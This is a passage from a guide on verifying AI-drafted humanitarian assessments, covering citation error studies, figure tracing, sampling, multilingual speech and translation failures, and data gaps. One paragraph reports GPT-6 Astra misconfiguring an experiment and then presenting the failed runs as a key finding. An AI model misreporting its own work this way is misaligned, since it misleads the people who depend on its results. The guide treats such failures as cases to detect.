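| Other residents | 15,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Kelda district | 40,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 65,000 |

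The district total is now 65,000, the sum of the highest figure for each group. The groups can be added because nobody belongs to both, and districts can be added for the same reason. A model that adds up each sector column first and then takes the highest total gets 55,000, which is 10,000 too low.

The overall protection figure already includes child protection, gender-based violence, mine action, and housing, land and property. If a draft adds 8,000 children at risk to Kelda's protection figure of 30,000, it counts those children twice. Checkers also need the current edition of the JIAF manual, since OCHA's staff and partners made minor revisions to the 2023 version in 2024.

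### How often a draft with citations is wrong

Retrieval with citations should reduce such errors. Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025), in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, counted how often the citations hold up. They built a system that writes a situation report, a short account of a crisis and the response to it, with no human involvement. They ran it on 13 events, including floods in Afghanistan and gang violence in Haiti, using 1,117 documents. Each event covered one week. The system works in six steps:

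1. Software splits the documents into paragraphs of four sentences and groups similar paragraphs into topics, from 6 to 32 per event.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes questions about each topic, and another program removes duplicates.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, discards questions that concern another country, politics, the distant past or future, or nothing specific.
4. For each remaining question, the system searches for relevant paragraphs, and Gemini answers from them with citations.
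5. A formula compares each claim with the paragraphs, mainly by counting shared words, and replaces citations that match poorly.
6. GPT-4o summarises the answers by topic and by UN development goal, and the system writes an executive summary from the same paragraphs.

A full report cost less than two dollars on average. People familiar with humanitarian work checked 130 answers, ten from each event. These answers contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations. The cited passages fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%.

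That leaves 17.7% of claims, about 174, with no support. But Decostanzi and colleagues give the unsupported share as 13.4%, about 131 claims, in their discussion of the same results, and do not explain the difference. Under either figure, answers averaged at least one unsupported claim each.

They also sorted the faulty citations by type. Of all citations, 5.1% were incorrect and 4.3% were unnecessary. Another 4.5% were inferred, meaning the model had interpreted or combined passages to reach a claim that none of them states. Only 3.0% involved fabricated content, so an agency that looks only for fabrication would miss most of the faulty citations.

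The checkers examined the answers from step 4, but nobody counted errors in the summaries that GPT-4o wrote from them, which are the part of the report busy people are most likely to read. A claim marked "supported" can still be false. The system also ignores tables, where many humanitarian reports put their figures. Because the formula in step 5 relies on shared words, it could attach a claim about one district to a nearly identical sentence about a neighbouring district.

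Decostanzi and colleagues conclude that such systems can produce accurate and verifiable reports on their own. "Verifiable" seems fair, since the citations allowed people to find the errors, but "accurate" is harder to accept when between one claim in eight and one in six has no support. A panel of five experts, four from UNICEF and one from Data Friendly Space, compared the system with two others and rated none of the three especially well for reliability. In SmartBook, one of the other two, citations at least partly supported 84% of a sample of 150 claims. Unsupported claims are therefore not confined to one design, although both systems ran on the same Gemini model for this test.

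### What newer evidence adds

Models have improved a great deal since Decostanzi and colleagues built their system in early 2025, so an agency that uses a current model will probably see fewer unsupported claims. The newer studies measure different things, so it is hard to tell from them how many fewer.

Zhang and Oussalah (2026), in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, tested how well models search ReliefWeb reports for claims that cash assistance had changed something, such as food security. Experts found an average of 2.2 such claims per report. Given general instructions, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus returned 13.8 per report and DeepSeek-V3 returned 10.5, because they also picked up claims about other kinds of aid. When the researchers restricted the models to cash assistance, the averages fell to 2.8 and 1.6.

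Zhang and Oussalah's best commercial set-up, which also required the model to copy the text supporting each claim, scored 91% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A small open-weight Llama model scored 94% after training on that set-up's output, which is encouraging for agencies that want to keep documents on their own servers. The narrow question produced most of the improvement, and the copied text added between one and four points. The test covered only English reports, used fairly old models and did not involve numbers, so it is better evidence for how to write instructions than for how far to trust a figure. Zhang and Oussalah recommend human review.

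Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested current models on work closer to an analyst's. In October, it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

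In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who traced the 22% would have found it in the data, but it measured a mistake in the set-up, much as the 70,000 figure in Kelda measures the reach of a flood and not the need for aid.

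Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, believes that errors have moved in this direction generally. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in such models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression of one model, and many aid workers rely on free tools that may be weaker, but it fits Epoch's example. If Mollick is right, reviewers should spend less time checking that a number exists and more time checking what it measures.

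### Tracing a figure to its origin

To check a figure properly, someone has to open the document it came from. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. List every figure in the draft, including severity levels and words that stand in for numbers, such as "most" or "doubled".
2. Open the document that the draft cites, then follow the figure back to whoever first published it.
3. Confirm the date, the area, the population and the definition in that original document.
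4. Recompute every total and percentage from the original numbers.
5. Record what you found, what you changed and who did the checking.

The second step often takes the longest. A draft may cite a news article that took its number from a situation report, whose writer took it from a clinic bulletin. Each writer may have rounded the number or dropped the lower end of a range. Three reports with the same figure may also have copied it from one place, in which case they don't confirm each other. If the checker can't get the original, the assessment should name the document they did find and mark the figure as unconfirmed.

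The relevant date for a figure is when people did the counting, since a report from June can contain a survey from January. Under the IASC manual, partners mark their findings on the context and the shocks as "initial" or "final" and can revise them until the analysis ends. A model that retrieves an initial figure may therefore cite a genuine document that partners have since revised.

Definitions are usually in a separate note. Each sector must document how it estimated its number of people in need. *JIAF – supporting tools* includes a template for that note and lists an example of how partners in Somalia derived their overall figures for 2024. If the agency gives its retrieval system the estimates without these notes, the model will lack the information needed to interpret them.

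A spreadsheet is better than a language model for the fourth step, because a colleague can inspect the formula. The record for Kelda might begin like this:

| Draft | Original | What the original covers | Action | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 in Kelda town need safe water | Water sector's estimate | June; whole district; all residents; people in need | Changed "town" to "district" | A. Rahimi |
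| Ministry counted 310 cholera cases | NGO clinic bulletin | 1 to 30 June; patients at six clinics; suspected cases | Credited the NGO; added "suspected" | A. Rahimi |
| 7,400 children out of school | None found | – | Deleted; wrote "no count available" | L. Moreau |

The second row shows why checkers need all four details. Someone who stopped after correcting the source would have left readers thinking that laboratories had confirmed 310 cases. In the third row, readers can see from the words "no count available" that there is a gap. If the checker had deleted the sentence, readers might have assumed that the schools were fine.

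### How many claims to check

Few agencies can check every claim in a draft against its source. A system like the one Decostanzi and colleagues built could produce a text like the Kelda draft for two dollars. If that draft contains 300 claims and comparing each one with its cited passage takes five minutes, checking them all would take 25 hours.

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of claims instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains at least one error is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten claims and an error rate of 18%, that is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%.

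| Share of claims that are wrong | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 13% | 75% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Checking ten claims is usually enough to find an unsupported one in a draft where 18% of claims lack support. If the only errors are fabrications in 3% of claims, a check of the same size will miss them about three times in four. The 3% that Decostanzi and colleagues report is a share of citations, so it is only a rough guide to the share of claims. As models improve and errors become rarer, a small sample is less likely to include one.

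Checking a sample also corrects few of the errors. At an error rate of 18%, 54 of Kelda's 300 claims are wrong. A checker who reads ten of the 300 claims will find and correct about two errors, leaving about 52. The sample is mainly useful for deciding whether the draft is good enough to keep working on.

For both reasons, someone should trace every figure that drives a decision and only sample the rest. A figure drives a decision if it affects the number of people in need, a severity level, a target, a budget or the order in which places receive aid. If Kelda's draft has 12 such figures and each takes 20 minutes to trace, tracing them all takes four hours. Checking a sample of 24 other claims at five minutes each adds two hours. The total of six hours is a quarter of the time a full check would take. The record should show which figures nobody traced, in case someone later wants to use one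 of them for a decision.

The sample should include claims from each major source, because errors tend to cluster. If the model misread the date of one report, everything it took from that report may be out of date. The agency can also decide in advance how to respond to errors. It could reasonably check every claim from the same document after one error, and check the entire draft or start again after errors from two different documents. The executive summary is short and widely read, so it makes sense to check all of it.

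### Whether a second model can do the checking

A second model can compare all 300 claims with their sources in minutes. It is less clear whether it can do so well enough, and the study by Decostanzi and colleagues gives only indirect evidence. They had a model judge whether answers were relevant to the questions, which is easier than judging whether a source supports a claim. The model's judgments matched people's 70% of the time. People considered 86% of the answers relevant, so marking every answer relevant would have matched their judgments 86% of the time.

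The published details also conflict. Decostanzi and colleagues report a precision of 69.5% and a recall of 97.1% for the judge. But a judge that recognised 97% of the relevant answers would have agreed with people on at least 84% of all answers, and this one agreed on only 70%. The two figures may have been swapped. In that case, out of 130 answers, the model wrongly rejected about 34 good ones and caught about 16 of the 18 bad ones, so it would be useful for flagging bad answers but would often flag good ones too. If the figures are correct as published, it approved many bad answers. The F1 score is 81% either way, so it can't be used to tell which reading is right. Their suggestion that automated judges can be a credible substitute for expert review needs better evidence.

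Their other automated check shows the danger of letting a model delete content. When Gemini filtered the questions in step 3, it kept only 76% of those that people would have kept. The rest never reached the report, and a reader cannot tell that they are missing. A checking model should therefore flag claims and leave deletion to people.

Using a second model from a different company also helps. Decostanzi and colleagues chose Gemini to filter GPT-4o's questions because a model that judges its own output may favour it. Models from different companies may still make the same mistake, such as treating "affected" as a synonym for "in need".

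One workable arrangement is to give the second model one claim at a time, with the complete cited document. The model has to copy the sentence that supports the claim, state the date, area, population and definition, and flag anything that doesn't match. People still trace the 12 decision figures themselves. Suppose that 52 of Kelda's other 288 claims are wrong, and that the model flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones. It flags about 66 claims, which a person can check in five and a half hours. About 10 errors remain among the 222 claims it didn't flag, an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 18% across all 288. If the model does catch 80% of the errors, this works much better than sampling alone.

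An agency can test that assumption with an assessment that people have already checked. A colleague plants 40 errors in a copy, ten of each kind: a neighbouring district's name, last year's figure, "affected" changed to "in need", and a range replaced by its upper figure. The model then reviews the copy. If it finds nine of the ten wrong districts but only three of the wrong definitions, people should check every definition themselves. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, so the real catch rate could well be lower.

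## Checking work across languages

Many interviews are recorded in a language that the analysts don't speak. Software transcribes and translates the speech, and a model then codes and summarises the translation. Each step uses the previous one's output without checking it, so a reviewer can find that the English summary matches the English transcript perfectly even though both are wrong.

### How one answer changes on its way to a summary

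In this invented example, a woman describes her family's needs. In English, her answer means:

> At the last distribution we did not get food. There are seventeen of us in the house. The children have fever. When my sister went for firewood, men untied her scarf.

In her community, "untied her scarf" means rape.

| Step | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Drops the short word for "not" | "We got food" |
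| Transcription | Writes "seven" for "seventeen" | "There are seven of us" |
| Translation | Treats her dialect as the standard language, in which her word for "fever" means "heat" | "The children are hot" |
| Translation | Takes the idiom literally | "Men untied her scarf" |
| Coding | Files the attack under "theft" | One minor theft |
| Summary | Omits the theft as an isolated incident | "A family of seven received food. The children suffer from the heat." |

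Real systems make similar mistakes. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, tested Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, on Sudanese Arabic. Whisper replaced some Sudanese forms with standard Arabic ones, and occasionally repeated a word many times or wrote "subscribe to the channel". Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVox*, found that models built for both speech and text often paraphrase a recording instead of transcribing it, and sometimes add plausible answers that nobody gave.

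Researchers usually score transcription by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words. If the woman's answer has 40 words in her language, leaving out "not" adds 2.5 percentage points to the rate, as much as misspelling "firewood". Spelling can also make a system look worse than it is, because many dialects have no standard spelling. When Hamed ignored common spelling differences, error rates on one set of recordings fell by 5 to 13 percentage points.

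### Tests in the languages of major crises

Awobade and colleagues compared speech systems in 20 African languages. The study's lead authors work for Intron, which makes Sahara v2, the system that performed best on Hausa. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026) reports tests of ten general systems and five trained specifically on Pashto. No version of Whisper produced recognisable Pashto script for more than 0.8% of the clips in one test set. Most versions produced text mainly in the script of Arabic, Dari or Urdu.

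Other tests cover more than transcription. *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*, by the software company Gooey.AI, used an AI judge to score answers to spoken health questions from 0 to 1. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (Gaim and Tesfamariam, 2026) tested how well six models wrote 100 numbers, dates, prices and similar items in Tigrinya words. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) measured how closely translations of about 2,000 sentences on COVID-19 matched human translations. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language access, published scores for its own Kanuri model in *w2v-bert-2.0-clearglobal-kanuri-asr-1.0.0*.

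| Language | Lowest word error rate for speech | Best result on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 19.5% (Sahara v2); 31% (Gemini 3 Flash) | Health questions: 0.71 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Fulani, or Fulfulde | 53% without extra training (Meta's Omnilingual) | Health questions: 0.59 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Pashto | 32.5% (a model trained on Pashto) | Health questions: 0.71 (GPT-5.5) |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43% (a Whisper trained on the same television programmes); 56.5% on another source, ignoring spelling (a smaller Whisper trained on Sudanese speech) | – |
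| Kanuri | About 13%, on clips from the model's own data collection | – |
| Tigrinya | – | Numbers in words: 65% correct (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Dari | – | Translation into English: 34 out of 100 (Aya 101) |

A dash means that none of these studies tested the task. The recordings differ, so a lower rate in one row does not prove that a language is easier. None of the studies covers Haitian Creole, and there seems to be no published test of a current model in Rohingya. The closest evidence is for the Chittagong dialect of Bengali, which is closely related to Rohingya. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) put the same 400 questions to 19 open-weight models in standard Bengali and nine dialects. They scored each dialect answer against the answer to the standard question. Answers in the Chittagong dialect averaged 5.44 out of 10, and those in the Tangail dialect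 averaged 7.68.

The choice of model matters a lot in the weaker languages. On Fulfulde health questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.59. Both worked from transcripts by the same speech recogniser, so the gap came from the language models. On a test of turning digits into Tigrinya words, scores ranged from 1% to 65%, although the lowest-scoring model mostly ran out of its text allowance. The test also required exact wording, and a transcriber does the reverse task, turning words into digits. The results are still a good reason for agencies to have interviewers type household sizes and other numbers into the form as digits during the interview.

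None of these studies tested the newest models, such as Fable 5.2, which may well do better. But published scores can also overstate how well a system works. The Pashto tests used only recordings of people reading aloud, because nobody has published test recordings of spontaneous Pashto. Rahman estimates that a system with a 35% error rate on read speech would have a 46% to 64% error rate on conversation.

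A good score may not carry over to new recordings either. One Pashto model with a published error rate of 14% had error rates of 35% and 59% on two other sets of recordings. Hamed trained a version of Whisper on three hours of Sudanese television, and its error rate for new speakers on the same programmes fell from 83% to 43%. It showed no significant improvement on recordings from another source. The 13% for Kanuri is promising, but an agency can't assume it will get the same result from interviews in a noisy camp.

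### Whether judgements and safeguards change with the language

A model may also judge the same facts differently in different languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos had Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, rate the urgency of an order to evacuate a flood zone. It rated the English version "high", the Bengali "medium", the Greek "very low" and the Hindi "not urgent". Native speakers rated all four "high". Another system had translated the order, so some of the differences may come from poor translation, but an agency that uses the two tools in sequence would get the same result.

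Stronger models may perform more consistently across languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) reports that models with more training to follow human intentions classified text about equally well across languages, including Lingala and Burmese. Open-weight models were more sensitive to the language of the prompt. Agencies that run open-weight models on their own servers to protect interview data therefore have the most reason to test them in each language.

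Safeguards can also vary by language. Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators, had eight linguists carry out 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. One question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that Gemini sometimes declined in English to list herbal remedies and advised medical care instead, but never did so in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish. A separate filter may not fix this. Mozilla.ai reports on its *Technical Content* page that guardrails, which check a model's answers against a policy, scored English and Farsi answers differently under identical policies. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found that even widely used languages other than English received minimal attention.

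These studies looked at classifications and advice to individuals, but did not test whether a summary of the same interviews changes with the language of the prompt. An agency can check this in an afternoon by requesting summaries of ten transcripts in English and in the local language, then asking a bilingual colleague to compare the needs each summary lists.

### Why back-translation and averages mislead

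Staff who can't read a language sometimes check a translation by having a model translate it back. Suppose the model turns the woman's idiom into "men untied her scarf" and then translates that literally into her language. Staff get her original wording back and see no error, but an English reader still doesn't know the idiom means that men raped her sister. A fluent model can also guess what a garbled translation was meant to say and repair it when translating back. And if the transcript has already lost the word "not", translating back can only reproduce the faulty transcript. A bilingual person needs to listen to the recording and compare it with the English.

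An average score across languages can hide a model's poor performance in one of them. In Ticona and Anastasopoulos's test of translation into English, Meta's NLLB had the best average of the four models, at 41 out of 100, but it scored only 6 on Dari, while Aya 101 scored 34. An agency in Afghanistan that chose by the average would have picked the wrong tool. The low Dari score may reflect a mistake in the test's set-up, since NLLB also did unusually badly on Latin American Spanish, but the average would hide that mistake too.

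Dialects raise the same problem within one language. *Arab Voices* (2026) compared the character error rates of 14 speech models. The model with the lowest error rate on standard Arabic, 4.2%, had a rate of 1,630% on Sudanese Arabic, which means it produced far more text than anyone had spoken. On the two Iraqi dialects, the lowest error rates were 54% and 62%.

CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* recommends publishing results for each language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 9,000 answers in Hausa, 700 in Kanuri and 300 in Shuwa Arabic, and that the system gets 2%, 10% and 50% of them wrong, respectively. The overall error rate is 4%, which sounds acceptable, but the system gets half of the Shuwa Arabic answers wrong.

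### A test for each language

A small test set is enough to identify the worst systems. An agency could ask native speakers to record 100 realistic answers of about a minute each on the phones its interviewers use. The answers should include negations, numbers, local idioms and the mix of languages people use in ordinary conversation. The speakers should include women and men, older people and displaced people, and cover the main dialects. Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska point out in *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the training data for language AI comes mostly from relatively privileged people who are online. They argue that the tools will never work adequately for other groups unless those groups help create and evaluate them.

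Two native speakers then independently transcribe and translate each answer, and a third settles their disagreements. The agency runs three tests:

1. The speech system transcribes the recordings.
2. The model translates the correct human transcripts.
3. The whole chain runs from recording to category of need.

Separate error rates for the first two tests show which part to replace. If the model translates written Hausa well but the speech system fails, interviewers could type the answers in Hausa. People should mark the results because an AI judge may miss too much. In Respond Crisis Translation's evaluation, linguists flagged disparities in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while the AI judge flagged them in only 159 and never expressed uncertainty.

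Markers should count the answers in which an error changes a need, a number or who did what to whom. A reasonable minimum standard is that at most 5 of the 100 answers contain such an error. The agency applies this standard to each language and, where it has enough recordings, to each dialect. The threshold is a judgement. The test is also only a rough guide, because the true error rate could be as high as 11% when five answers are bad. A system that fails in a language should not produce counts or summaries in that language.

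Simple automatic checks can catch some failures during live use by flagging transcripts that are in the wrong script, repeat a phrase many times, or are far too long for their recordings. In Hamed's test of an untrained Whisper model, runaway output affected only about 1.4% of clips but caused 14% of the word errors. These checks won't catch a missing "not", so someone should also listen to a random sample of recordings in each language.

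Protection cases need a human interpreter even if the system passes. A model that handles 20 idioms for sexual violence correctly could still fail on 14% of such idioms, and people may invent new ones to avoid speaking openly. Interviewers can tick a box on the form when an answer suggests violence, abuse or discrimination, which sends the recording to a trained interpreter. Native speakers can also list known idioms for software to search for in the original-language transcripts, though this works only if the transcription is good. The agency should ask whether the person prefers a female interpreter or someone from outside the community, and should restrict access to the recording because a voice can identify someone.

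### Cost and the realistic alternative

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a native speaker needs 20 minutes to transcribe and translate a one-minute answer. Two people who each do this for the 100 answers in a test set need 67 hours between them. Recording the answers, settling disagreements and marking the system's output brings the total to 90 hours. If the system passes, people check 200 of the survey's 2,000 answers at five minutes each, which takes 17 hours, and an interpreter spends 20 hours on 60 protection cases. The whole process, including the test, takes 127 hours, compared with 667 for translating everything by hand. For a survey of fewer than about 290 answers, working by hand is quicker, unless the agency can reuse the test set.

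Testing a system takes much less data than building one. According to *TWB Voice*, CLEAR Global and 135 contributors compiled more than 111 hours of recordings to build speech recognition tools in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic for north-east Nigeria. The test set contains less than two hours of speech.

Few agencies have a full team of translators to compare a model with. CLEAR Global used to provide translation in north-east Nigeria as a shared, grant-funded service, and persuaded agencies to work in Kanuri, Fulfulde and other languages besides Hausa. When the service ended, many agencies struggled to find a suitable replacement, according to CLEAR Global's *From words to impact* (2025). Haas, who researches data protection in humanitarian action, argues that agencies should judge an AI system against the alternatives available to them. Without such a system, many recorded answers would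 never be analysed.

That is a good argument for using an imperfect system to help people find important recordings. If a rough transcript mentions a clinic or an attack, an interpreter can start listening there. It is a weaker argument for counting needs from the same transcript, because a wrong figure can do more harm than an obvious gap. If the Kanuri system fails its test, native speakers can translate a random sample of 100 of the 2,000 answers in about 33 hours. The sample would show how common a need is among those interviewed to within about 10 percentage points, though it would miss most individual cases. The assessment should then state that nobody analysed the other 1,900 answers.

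## Finding the people missing from the evidence

The checks described so far start from answers, reports or figures that someone has collected, so they miss people whom nobody interviewed. A reviewer can trace every number in a draft to its source and still approve an assessment that leaves out most of a district.

### Who drops out, and what a model adds

Many of these gaps existed before AI. Enumerators can't reach areas under attack or cut off by floods. Displaced people in a camp are easy to find, but those who rent rooms or stay with relatives are hard to tell from their neighbours. Phone surveys leave out people without phones, and samples drawn from registration lists leave out people without papers. A deaf woman can't answer a questionnaire that an interviewer reads aloud. If a husband answers for his wife, the survey records what he thinks she needs. Some people also avoid the count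 because they fear what a government or armed group would do with the list. Rohingya refugees had reason to fear this after their data reached Myanmar.

If no report mentions hunger in a district, a language model may describe hunger there as limited, or omit the district. It may also give the most attention to the places with the most reports. Haas warns that systems trained on uneven data can come to associate urgency with past visibility, such as media coverage and donor projects, instead of need. If the instructions call for a paragraph on every district, the model may fill in a district the documents don't cover with details typical of the region. An agency can test for this by adding a made-up district to the list. The only correct response is a statement that the documents contain nothing about it.

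### How the worst-off district comes last

In this invented example, an agency has 100 reports on four districts and asks a model where hunger is worst. The last column shows what a household survey finds two months later.

| District | Reports | Reports that describe severe hunger | Model's ranking | People without enough food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lomar | 60 | 24 | 1 | 20% |
| Pesk | 25 | 10 | 2 | 30% |
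| Ortha | 12 | 5 | 3 | 25% |
| Imbra | 3 | 1 | 4 | 65% |

The model has ranked the districts by how many reports describe severe hunger. Lomar has an airstrip and a dozen aid offices, so people write about it often. All three reports on Imbra come from its only town, which food trucks still reach. Ranking by the share of reports instead still puts Imbra last, at 33% against at least 40% elsewhere. Checking the summary's figures against their sources would not reveal that the rest of Imbra is missing, because every figure matches.

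A population estimate can go wrong in the same way. Imbra district has 50,000 people, 10,000 of them in the town. One report found that 20% of the townspeople lacked food. A model that applies this rate to the whole district will estimate that 10,000 people lack food. But the report covers only the town, so the total could be anywhere from 2,000, if everyone in the villages has enough food, to 42,000, if nobody there does. The later survey estimated 32,500.

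The number of people facing crisis-level hunger or worse fell from 296 million in 2024 to 266 million in 2025, according to a European Commission release carried in PEER's *Food crises no respite* (2026). But the 2024 figure covers 53 countries and the 2025 figure covers only 47. The share of the analysed population facing this level of hunger rose slightly, from 22.3% to 22.9%. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes the apparent fall largely to missing data. Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, which lacked comparable figures for 2025, had more than 27 million people facing this level of hunger in 2024. If that number stayed the same in 2025, the absence of these three countries from the data accounts for about nine tenths of the fall. A model that compared only the two totals would report that hunger had dropped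 by 10%.

### What the aid cuts removed

The gaps are growing because agencies have less money for surveys. The figures below come from *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026*, by an OCHA team at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, and *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, published by the Center for Global Development and co-written by a senior WFP analyst. REACH runs large household surveys, and IOM is the UN's migration agency.

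| Source of data | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| WFP household interviews | 1.1 million in 2024 | 800,000 in 2025 |
| WFP offices with real-time monitoring | 35 in 2022 | 18 in 2025 |
| REACH multi-sector assessments | 16 in 2024 | 14 in 2025, about half of them nationwide |
| IOM displacement tracking in Somalia | Nationwide in 2024 | Four or five locations expected in 2026 |

In Sudan, IOM cancelled the contracts of more than 100 enumerators, which disrupted displacement tracking until emergency money arrived. Fewer than half of the malnutrition surveys planned there for 2025 took place, although parts of the country were in famine that year. By early 2026, UNHCR and IOM had each lost about 40% of their data staff. UNHCR also registered fewer refugees, and refugees waited longer to be registered, so any sample drawn from its lists will miss more people.

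FEWS NET, the American famine-warning service, was offline from January to June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. In the March 2026 round of West Africa's hunger analysis, only two of 18 countries could contribute newly collected field data.

OCHA's team found that 68% of key data across 22 crises was available and up to date at the end of 2025, down from 74% a year earlier. It describes this decline as marginal compared with the cuts. The measure can understate the loss, because data count as up to date if they meet the schedule each organisation sets for itself. WFP has cut household surveys from two rounds a year to one and reduced its samples, but an annual survey can still count as up to date. Data on humanitarian needs improved by 30%, but that figure excludes Ethiopia, Palestine, Myanmar and Venezuela, where the data either don't exist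 or are too sensitive to share.

Agencies prioritised surveys in the most severe crises, which is sensible when they can't afford them all. But WFP has stopped monitoring some areas that it considered less vulnerable, and that judgement becomes less reliable as the last survey gets older. If conditions there deteriorate, a model will still be relying on old, reassuring reports.

Other kinds of data can fill some gaps. The Center for Global Development reports that mobile network records helped WFP find 70,000 newly displaced people in one sudden emergency and bring them rations. Such records can easily miss families without phones, so agencies still need another way to find them.

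### Whether population maps can fill the gaps

When nobody has visited an area, analysts often estimate its population from a gridded map. These maps divide the land into small squares and spread census totals across them, sometimes using satellite images of buildings or night-time lights.

*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tested five population maps against records from 307 dam projects in 35 countries. Dam authorities had reported how many people they resettled, and the outline of each reservoir showed where those people had lived. The researchers added up the population each map placed inside the outline and compared it with the reported number.

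| Map | Average error |
|---|---|
| WorldPop | −53% |
| GWP | −65% |
| GRUMP | −67% |
| LandScan | −68% |
| GHS-POP | −84% |

Suppose 17,000 people live in a valley and 40% of them lack safe water. A map that undercounted them by WorldPop's average error would show about 8,000 residents, and the agency would plan for 3,200 people without safe water instead of 6,800.

The study's sample is unusual, with 203 of its 307 areas in China, and the maps tested cover years only up to 2010. WorldPop's error also shrank from about −80% for 2000 to −32% for 2010.

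WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* reports that a team including producers of several of the maps disputes the conclusion. The maps often treat lakes and rivers as fixed, so they can show nobody living where a reservoir now lies, even for a year when villages stood there. The team argues that the maps count these people in nearby squares, and that differences between the maps largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. It also notes that the study's areas hold less than 0.05% of the world's population.

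This is a good reason not to conclude that half the world's rural people are missing. Láng-Ritter and colleagues have since accepted part of the point. They note in Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. But agreement between the maps over a wider area doesn't prove the maps right, because they all depend on censuses. The researchers suspect that the censuses miss rural people, and the reply, as WorldPop summarises it, doesn't settle whether they do.

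Misplacing a village by five kilometres barely changes a district's total, but it can lead staff to put a well or clinic in the wrong place. WorldPop also acknowledges that current maps do not reliably register when a settlement has been dismantled, destroyed or flooded. A map could show residents in a village that an army burned last month, and nobody at the site where they now shelter. *Addressing bias in national population density models*, a study of rural Senegal, warns that night-time lights are misleading where people have no electricity. A figure from a map is an estimate, so an assessment should give the map's name and year beside it.

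### Interviewing simulated people

Some researchers have asked a model to answer as a person in the crisis would. In 2025, the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research presented Amina, an avatar of a refugee in Chad's Metche camp. Albrecht (2025) explains in *Does the United Nations need agents?* that AI agents first gathered dozens of surveys, reports and articles about refugees in the area, along with local news, religious texts and social media posts. The avatar answers questions in Amina's voice by retrieving information from this material.

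Albrecht asked the avatar 20 questions from four surveys of refugees that were not among its documents. It got 16 right, or 80%. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be from about 56% to 94%.

The test was also easier than it sounds. Answering "yes" to all twelve yes-or-no questions would have got ten right, while the avatar got eight. When asked to name the main group among the refugees, the avatar gave the survey's own figure of nearly 90% women and children, which it had probably found in another document.

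Two of the four errors concerned schooling. The avatar said it had gone to school, but 77% of the women in the survey had not. It also said its children had attended school in Sudan, but in 54% of households the children had not. Educated people may be overrepresented in the written material it draws on. In the other two errors, it couldn't say whether it had anaemia or had been vaccinated against measles. A real refugee might not know about anaemia without a blood test either.

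Albrecht marked an answer as correct if it matched the survey's most common answer. For example, 58% had borrowed money, so "yes" was correct. An assessment needs that percentage, which a single avatar can't supply. This marking also hides groups with unusual needs, because any answer that differs from the most common one counts as wrong.

In a much larger test, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models 961 questions from existing surveys and asked them to estimate what share of people would choose each answer. The researchers worked out how many randomly chosen people they would need to survey to get the same average squared error. By this measure, the models' estimates were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 people, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best.

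For populations with less presence online, such as those in the Afrobarometer surveys, even the best model was only as informative as interviews with 13 to 17 people. If 60% of a population would answer "yes", an estimate from a sample of that size is typically off by 12 to 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 100 interviews. None of the surveys focused on people in a humanitarian crisis, for whom models may well be less accurate. If each interview cost $20 (an invented figure), the best model would save an agency at most $340 on a survey.

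Asking several models adds little because they make the same mistakes. All 16 models together provided as much information as 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between two models is not a reason to trust either one.

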